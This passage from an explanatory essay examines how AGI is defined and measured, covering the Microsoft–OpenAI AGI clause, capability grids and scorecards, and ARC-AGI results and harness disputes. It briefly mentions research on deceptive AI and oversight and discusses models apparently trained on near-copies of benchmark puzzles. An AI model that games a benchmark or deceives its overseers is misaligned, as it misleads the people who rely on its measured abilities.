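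The remaining trap, "normalized exclusion", is the habit of setting goals without involving the people affected or experts from other fields. The paper's example is photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Journalists reported the fault in 2015, and it persisted more than eight years later. The price of computing power also keeps most universities from competing with large companies, so those companies have more influence over what the field studies.

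Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve users, data workers and people from other disciplines in choosing them. Computing power could then go to a range of projects instead of mostly to AGI. If the field insists on a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as hard to define as AGI, but they reply that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a product meets people's needs.

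Their evidence that the traps exist is stronger than their evidence that the term AGI makes them worse. The photo software had a narrow purpose, and its fault appeared years before AGI became a common company slogan, so dropping the term would not have prevented it. To show that the term does harm, someone would have to compare research framed around AGI with similar research that is not. They concede that a better definition might avoid some of the traps, but they doubt it would be enough, because "intelligence" and "general" raise hopes and fears however carefully a researcher defines them.

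### Why more evidence may not end the dispute

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept, one that competent people will go on disputing because applying it involves both describing something and judging it. Democracy is a standard example. Two people may know every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about how democratic it is, because one gives more weight to majority rule and the other to minority rights. To qualify, a disputed word must also meet other conditions, including that the people disputing it know that others use it differently and all trace their own use back to a shared original example.

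*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that AGI partly fits this description. "Intelligence" is a term of praise, it has many components, and new cases can change how people apply it. The paper leaves open whether the rivals share an original example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general.

Aguilera Briones concludes that evidence about what machines can do will not settle the dispute by itself. This is plausible for a system that meets some definitions of AGI and fails others. But progress in AI could still end most of the dispute by producing a machine that meets every serious definition.

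Rival parties can each use the open question to their advantage. A company raising money benefits if investors think AGI is here or very near, but it may prefer regulators to think AGI is far off. Aguilera Briones observes that one firm can take both positions with different audiences. Whoever controls the definition also controls when anyone can announce success, and that announcement can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation.

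Aguilera Briones therefore proposes a procedure for judging definitions instead of adding another one. The user scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and gives a reason for each score, but never adds up the scores. OpenAI's charter definition gets "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | Question | Why the charter's definition scores only "partial" |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could independent evaluators agree on the result? | It is unclear whether a system must actually replace workers or only be able to |
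| Generality | Does the definition fix a broad range of tasks in advance? | It covers many occupations, but whoever applies it chooses which |
| Autonomy | Must the system act on its own? | The definition requires autonomy but gives no condition to check |
| Standard | Better than whom, or than what? | It names human workers, but not their skill or cost |
| Stability | Will the test mean the same thing later? | Nobody keeps a record of how the list of occupations may change |

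The user then asks who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote the definition and can gain from either verdict. The charter names no certifier and offers no appeal, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it would revise the wording. Aguilera Briones records these facts separately from the scores because an author with a stake in the verdict can still write a good definition.

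Aguilera Briones demonstrates the procedure on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support the claim under a definition based on task performance, if evaluators accepted the choice of tasks. It did not support the claim under a definition that required the adult's full range of abilities, because the models had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. The claim also failed Chollet's standard, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the hidden puzzles. Systems have since improved greatly on Chollet's benchmarks, so anyone using the procedure today would need newer evidence. But the example still shows how a speaker can mention "a well-educated adult" without specifying whether the machine must beat that person at many things or match them at everything.

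Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would reach the same scores. The criteria also suit only a public verdict on whether AGI has arrived. A forecaster might prefer a definition that follows a measurable trend, and a safety regulator might want one that gives early warning, even if some warnings are false. Aguilera Briones adds that research on deceptive AI, human oversight and dangerous capabilities can proceed without anyone deciding what counts as AGI.

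### When AGI meant $100 billion

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies had to agree on what AGI meant. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman, and it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore use the threat of a declaration as leverage, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

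The profit figure comes from a later, unpublished agreement that the two companies made in 2023. The news site The Information described it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes that report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. OpenAI was then losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

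Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, but nobody considers its advertising system AGI. A machine that could do any scientist's job would fail the test if its owner could only give its work away. The clause makes more sense as a financial arrangement. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and this threshold meant that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those returns in full. Even so, the parties could have argued for years over whether a system was "able" to generate profits it had not yet made.

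The companies changed the arrangement twice more. OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel's decision. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed.

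Two months later they removed the link. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*.

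As Aguilera Briones notes, the companies did not explain in the published terms why they made the change. Other industries have moved away from vague triggers because they lead to lawsuits. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* cites catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what the bonds covered. Issuers now prefer triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. OpenAI and Microsoft likewise replaced AGI with calendar dates and a cap on payments.

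The episode is strong evidence that people with money at stake adjust the meaning of AGI to suit their purposes. It provides almost no information about how capable OpenAI's models were at any point, because the companies were negotiating over who would get paid.

### What a speaker's interest can show

A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it, but the speaker's interest affects how far listeners should rely on their word. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100 companies have built AGI and 90% of those 20 announce it, which gives 18 true announcements. If 60% of the other 80 companies also announce it for the publicity, there are 48 false announcements, and only 27% of all announcements are true. If only 5% of those 80 did so, there would be 4 false announcements, and 82% of all announcements would be true.

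It is therefore reasonable to give less weight to announcements by companies that sell AI, or by Huang, whose company sells the chips. Siegler treated OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" as marketing, and thought it undercut the company's real progress and would not help with the growing backlash against AI. But this applies only to claims that readers must take on trust, because a test that outsiders can repeat is equally good evidence whoever benefits from the result. Critics have interests too. Hanna and Bender recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their essay, but that is no reason to dismiss their argument, since readers can check it for themselves.

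AI Now also argues that people who warn about AGI help the industry by making flawed systems look all-powerful, and it cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, so a commercial motive is unlikely. His warnings may still have helped the industry, but that would not make them wrong.

Much of the critics' case is about how people use the word "AGI", and good evidence supports that part. OpenAI used one definition in public and another in a private agreement, and many people use the term without defining it. The critics also make claims about power: who receives the money, who sets the goals, and who bears the burdens. Researchers can check those claims against budgets, contracts and lobbying records, and the claims could be true whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

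The critics also make claims about the technology, which need separate evidence. Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words. This is accurate about how developers first train them, but it does not settle what they can do, because predicting the next line of a proof or a program well may require a good deal of mathematics or programming. AI Now endorses the view that large models can only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. It also cites a March 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly five hundred AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Expert opinion is relevant, but it is a forecast that later results can overturn. Anyone who cites this survey also has to assume that the respondents attached some definite meaning to "AGI".

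The critique of power may even give a reason to expect further progress. If talk of AGI attracts investment, as AI Now argues, the money buys chips and researchers, which may produce more capable systems even if the talk was exaggerated. The Strategic Computing Initiative shows that investment can also fail to produce them. Finding out which is happening now requires looking at the systems. Siegler does this when he points to a different detail of the Astra launch, OpenAI's statement that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. He thinks that if this kind of work accelerates, it could matter far more than any declaration of AGI.

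### Does talk of AGI draw attention from present harms?

Many critics would answer that even an accurate forecast can do damage if it draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now, for example through biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. The objection depends on worries about AI competing with one another, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they more often reinforce one another.

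Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

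This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, in which one fear pushes out another in the public's mind, but weaker evidence about institutions. A parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget, so they may have to choose even if their members care about both problems. A survey of newspaper readers also cannot test AI Now's claims that warnings of extinction have reduced the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down, and have encouraged an arms race with China.

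*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at politics as well as public opinion and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, though it allows for some distraction. One of its examples is California governor Gavin Newsom, who in September 2024 signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. This shows that one state could consider both kinds of risk in the same month, but not how much more it might have done about present harms if nobody had raised catastrophic risks.

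Warnings of extinction may be too weak to draw much public support away from campaigns on other AI risks, such as those to jobs and child safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Safety groups that rely on extinction warnings may therefore be spending their limited time and money on the message least likely to move people.

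## The view that AGI is vague but can be defined and measured

OpenAI and Microsoft could stretch the term AGI to fit a contract because nobody had set a threshold for it. Many useful words are vague in the same way. Adulthood has no exact starting point, but countries set a voting age, and the rule works even though the choice of age is partly arbitrary. Many researchers likewise accept that the everyday term AGI is vague and try to replace it with a definition precise enough to test.

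A vague boundary can still separate two very different conditions. *AGI considered harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AGI with the point at which machines outperformed people at mechanical work. Nobody can date that point, because pumps, looms and cranes each took over at a different time, but the world was clearly different afterward. According to the post, the moment when AI becomes better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks will probably be just as blurred, but people can still plan for it.

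### Useful from a distance

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the vagueness of AGI used to be harmless but no longer is. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, every AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam, and every version of AGI was far away in roughly the same direction, so people could talk about moving toward AGI without saying which version they meant. If AI had then improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

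AI progress was "jagged", with models becoming excellent at some difficult tasks while still failing easier ones. Years may therefore pass between a system meeting one definition of AGI and meeting another. Toner says the term stopped being useful in 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. By 2026 one person could use "AGI" for an existing model with tools, another for a machine that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious copy of the human brain.

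Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared defining AGI to driving towards the Bay Area. From far away the name of the region is enough to steer by, but close up the driver has to choose a town. The LessWrong post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* had earlier made the same point with a holiday in New York, where everyone agrees to buy the plane tickets and argues about Brooklyn or Broadway later. The post concluded that people disagree so much about whether AGI is here because it is very close.

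A commenter joked in reply that people also disagree heavily about the second coming, so it "must be upon us". People may disagree about AGI because it is close, but they could also disagree because they have no idea how far away it is. Finding out how close AI is to any version of AGI requires measuring what AI can do.

Toner recommends naming a specific milestone and saying why it would matter. Her examples include AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. This is good advice, and anyone who says "AGI" and then states a testable definition has already followed most of it. Toner still accepts "superintelligence" as a term for AI far beyond today's, though she admits it is another fuzzy cloud. By her reasoning, that word will also stop being useful if AI gets close to that level.

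### Does constant redefinition show failure?

Some critics think the many definitions of AGI are a sign of a failing project. They rely on a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who wrote in the 1970s that when a research programme's predictions fail, scientists usually keep its central ideas and adjust its secondary assumptions. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They then found Neptune almost exactly where they had calculated it would be. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts that turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

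According to this argument, the central idea of AGI research is that general intelligence is on its way, and researchers adjust the definition to preserve that idea. When chatbots passed informal Turing tests but reasoned badly, researchers dropped the test and talked about levels of capability. When models did well on benchmarks but disappointed businesses, the discussion moved to economic value. Finally, some people declared that existing systems were AGI. On this account, each new definition was easier to meet than the one before, and none produced any predictions.

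If Toner and Irving are right, many definitions should have existed early without causing much trouble, and the quarrels should have started once systems met some definitions but not others. If AGI research is instead degenerating, new definitions should appear after disappointments, be easier to meet than the old ones, and not lead to successful predictions.

The dates fit Toner and Irving's view better. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine well-known accounts of AGI or something like it, beginning with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and at least six of them are older than ChatGPT. OpenAI published its economic definition in 2018, so it cannot have been a reaction to disappointing products several years later. The disputes over whether AGI has arrived are more recent. Toner cites serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that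 it had, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Morris and colleagues do not require an AGI to perform physical tasks, and they mention in the same passage that robots lag behind other AI. This looks like the shrinking that the critics describe. But some standards have risen. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the technology research firm Forrester complains that independent experts keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark have twice replaced it with a harder one.

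In 2025 a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited that score as evidence against AGI in the very near term. It recommended ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, and its successor as better measures of progress towards AGI than any other the writer knew. By November 2026 a single model had scored above 95% on both, although it needed the more favourable of two test set-ups on the newer one. This does not prove that AGI has arrived, but a programme whose systems pass tests that sceptics chose in advance is not degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

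### A grid of breadth and skill

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid instead of a single finishing line. One side of the grid separates narrow systems from general ones, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new ones. The other side gives the level of performance:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
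- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

Skilled adults are those who have the relevant skill, so the grid compares a system's English writing only with that of people fluent and literate in English. A general system's level is the highest it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" because it could write short essays as well as the median skilled adult but was much weaker at mathematics and getting facts right.

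The grid makes some disputes easier to settle. Morris and colleagues match Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, with Competent AGI, and OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what a system can do but have different rows of the grid in mind. The researchers also rate a system on what it could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A machine able to do a lawyer's work would be rated as having that ability even if the law barred it from court.

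The main objection is that the grid cannot yet classify a borderline system. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are not consistent at everything either. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90%. With a different list of 100 tasks, the same system might pass only 60.

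"Competent" is also a higher standard than it sounds. No one is as good as the median translator, the median accountant and the median programmer all at once. A system that matched all three would have a wider range of skills than any person, even though it was only average at each.

### Ten abilities on one scorecard

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply the list of tasks that the grid lacks. Their standard is a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. They took ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tests meant for people. Under their definition, a system that scores 100% is AGI.

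| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
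| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after rotating it | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

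Each ability is divided further. Of the ten points for reasoning, four are for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adapting. Of the ten points for retrieving memories, six are for fluency and four for not making things up, and neither model earned any of those four. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by some of the authors, explains that they wanted people with different forecasts to argue about the same thing.

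*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores, because strength in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say a system that scored 90% in total but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument against using an average at all. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scores zero in at least one area.

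Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70%, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. The order of the two models would not change, because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability. So the comparison between them is much more reliable than the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

A deeper problem is construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists can learn about a person's memory by asking them to recall a list of digits because people who do well on that test tend to do well on many others. A computer can store a million digits perfectly and have none of the related abilities. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many psychological tests might not be valid for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues ask evaluators to reword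 questions and use new ones, which helps catch memorised answers but does not show that abilities cluster in machines as they do in people.

Aguilera Briones credits this definition with fixing its range of abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones a favoured system lacks. But it measures how many areas a system covers, not how well the system copes with unfamiliar conditions. It also leaves open whether a system that acts only when prompted can qualify. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one standard version of the human theory lists sixteen abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones. In other respects their standard is stricter than its name suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastery of every area, including calculus, and many well-educated adults would fall short.

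In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which also draws on psychology and includes Legg and Morris among its authors. It also lists ten abilities, but a different set: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics and general knowledge are not listed separately. Two teams that started from research on the human mind produced different lists, which suggests that this research does not determine which abilities should count.

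Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, describe how the framework should work. Evaluators test the AI on tasks it has not seen, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and locate the AI in the range of human results for each ability. This would compare the AI with real people, which Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard does not do. But the human sample sets a different standard from the 2023 grid. A system could answer legal questions better than most adults and still do worse than most lawyers.

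The framework's main weakness was that many of its tests did not exist at launch, so it was mostly a plan for measuring AGI. Burnell and Kelly identify learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in testing. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities.

### Efficiency at learning

Chollet observes that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He instead measures skill-acquisition efficiency. For each task, he takes the difficulty of going beyond what the system has already seen and divides it by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience of the task. He then averages the results over a chosen range of tasks.

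Suppose two systems start with 2 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same standard on a task of difficulty 1, but one needs 8 units of practice and the other 98. The first scores 1/10 and the second 1/100, so the first is ten times as efficient, though they are equally skilled. Chollet defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do in their measure of universal intelligence, so nobody can calculate them exactly. He created ARC-AGI as a practical substitute.

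The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the history of the series. The original coloured-grid puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, and each puzzle is unique so that memorised answers are useless. In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% with a program that searched combinations of handwritten rules. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with a model that trained further during the test. The breakthrough then came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

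ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required more steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30 on the first version. o3's score of 3% was typical at first, but GPT-5.5 reached 85% in April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from training on very similar puzzles. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the number code that ARC-AGI assigns to its colours, although nobody had given it the code or mentioned the benchmark. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and learn from the correct solutions. The real test then requires much less ability to adapt.

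### Games without instructions

For the third version, which appeared in March 2026, the foundation set up a small game studio. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to sixteen colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private.

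Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck.

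The score depends on efficiency. An AI that takes a actions on a level where the human baseline is h scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the gain from beating the baseline. Taking twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and taking five times as many scores 4%, at which point the foundation stops the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an AI that matches human efficiency on the first four levels but fails the last scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, while one that completes all five with twice as many actions as people scores 25%.

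Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored highest at launch, with 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. These models had only a minimal harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and the format of a test. When researchers at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness they had developed with three of the public games, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the ingenuity of the people who build them, and kept them off its official leaderboard.

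OpenAI objected that the official set-up hid what its models could do. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. These settings give no hints about the games, and they make the test more like the one people took, since human players remember what they were just thinking.

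By September the foundation was reporting results from both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, both on private games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result disproved the foundation's expectation that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

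Astra's scores of 99.9% with an adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness are both real, but they measure different things. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase. Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result with the standard harness.

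Other harness results are harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The foundation does not normally verify results from outside harnesses. It has also shown that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

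In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, at 79%, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC-AGI-3 was therefore saturated with the adapted set-up, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to separate them, but scores with the standard harness could still rise.

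ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's success, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this afterward. This position is reasonable, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of real life. Still, it means that ARC-AGI can provide strong evidence against a claim to AGI but only limited evidence for one.

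Togelius (2025), who studies AI and games, sees a more general problem with definitions that cover everything a human could do. People keep inventing new tasks, and a carpenter in ancient times could not have known that humans could do software engineering. Testers who instead sample skills from a fixed list, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, have to defend the list.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures only part of what Chollet meant by efficiency. It counts actions within a game, but not the enormous amount of text and code a model trained on or the computation it uses between moves. Astra needed less experience in the games than people did to learn them, but its run at 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

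### One model, several verdicts

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. Forrester's analysts judged it by criteria they had published in August 2025, which define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Nobody has published a score for Astra under the system of Hendrycks and colleagues, so any verdict under that system is an inference from what Forrester reports about the model's memory.

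| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Whether it outperforms people at most paid work, with high autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | Which tasks count, and how many it must pass |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly not | It does not retain what it learns |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not shown | It learns efficiently in simple games, but the definition covers any human skill |
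| Forrester | Yes, barely | It learns within a session and builds its own tools |

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and had the best results of any model on professional work. Astra is therefore far above the median skilled adult in mathematics. But beating other models at professional work does not show that Astra beats people at most of that work, which the charter requires. Astra's place on the grid of Morris and colleagues is uncertain mainly because it depends on which tasks are tested. A list full of mathematics, programming and writing would favour a rating of "Competent", while one that gave more weight to learning over time would not.

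Forrester disagrees most sharply with Hendrycks and colleagues about memory. According to Forrester, Astra worked out unfamiliar games and wrote its own software for them, but "the learning dies with the run". Forrester considers learning within a single session just enough. The scorecard assigns 10% to storing lasting memories, so a model that stores none can score at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues also regard long working memory as a workaround for this weakness, and the adapter that raised Astra's score to 99.9% relies on a similar workaround.

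Forrester's "yes" also depends on a low standard for independence. Its first stage of AGI only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which many people would call narrow AI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. An employer who assumed Forrester was using the charter's definition might expect Astra to do a job unattended, but Forrester claimed only that it could do one under supervision.

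## The view that AGI already exists

Forrester was not the first to say that AGI had arrived. In 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, made that claim about the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Those models still invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas is the Google vice president who objects when people say AGI and mean superintelligence, and Peter Norvig is a Stanford computer scientist who used to direct research at Google. In February 2026, four other researchers defended the same conclusion in the journal *Nature*. The debate was mostly academic until Astra's release that September brought it to the public.

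### General but weak

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use. But it could repeat steps and choose between them depending on earlier results, so engineers could program it, unlike its predecessors, for almost any calculation. Later computers were far better but general in the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think language models had also become general by 2023 and would improve over the coming decades.

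Earlier AI programs did only the tasks their engineers designed them for. MYCIN, from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. The 2023 models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, worked in dozens of languages, and in some cases handled images and sound. The essay gives special weight to another kind of breadth, the ability to learn a new task from the prompt. If a user defines "equiantonyms" as opposites with the same number of letters, a model that has never seen the word can offer "give" and "take".

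This is a good argument about breadth. But the essay also says that the models were competent at almost any information task that a person can do in words and someone can score, and later measurements don't support that. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT only "Emerging" in 2023, and GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the essay to earlier overconfidence about AI, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. Marcus also thinks that reliable reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that a good test should decide the matter, regardless of how a system was built, and that a test that passes the wrong systems should be improved. They admit that many existing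 tests have this fault. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do much else that lawyers do, but a model that passes may have been trained narrowly on that type of question.

"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" gives four reasons why people hesitate to call existing models AGI: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep humans special, and fear of the economic consequences. Only the doubts about the tests bear on whether the models are AGI. The other three are motives for doubt, which do not show that the doubt is mistaken.

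### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, base their case on how people judge one another. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist and Leon Bergen is a linguist. Their argument has five steps:

1. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.
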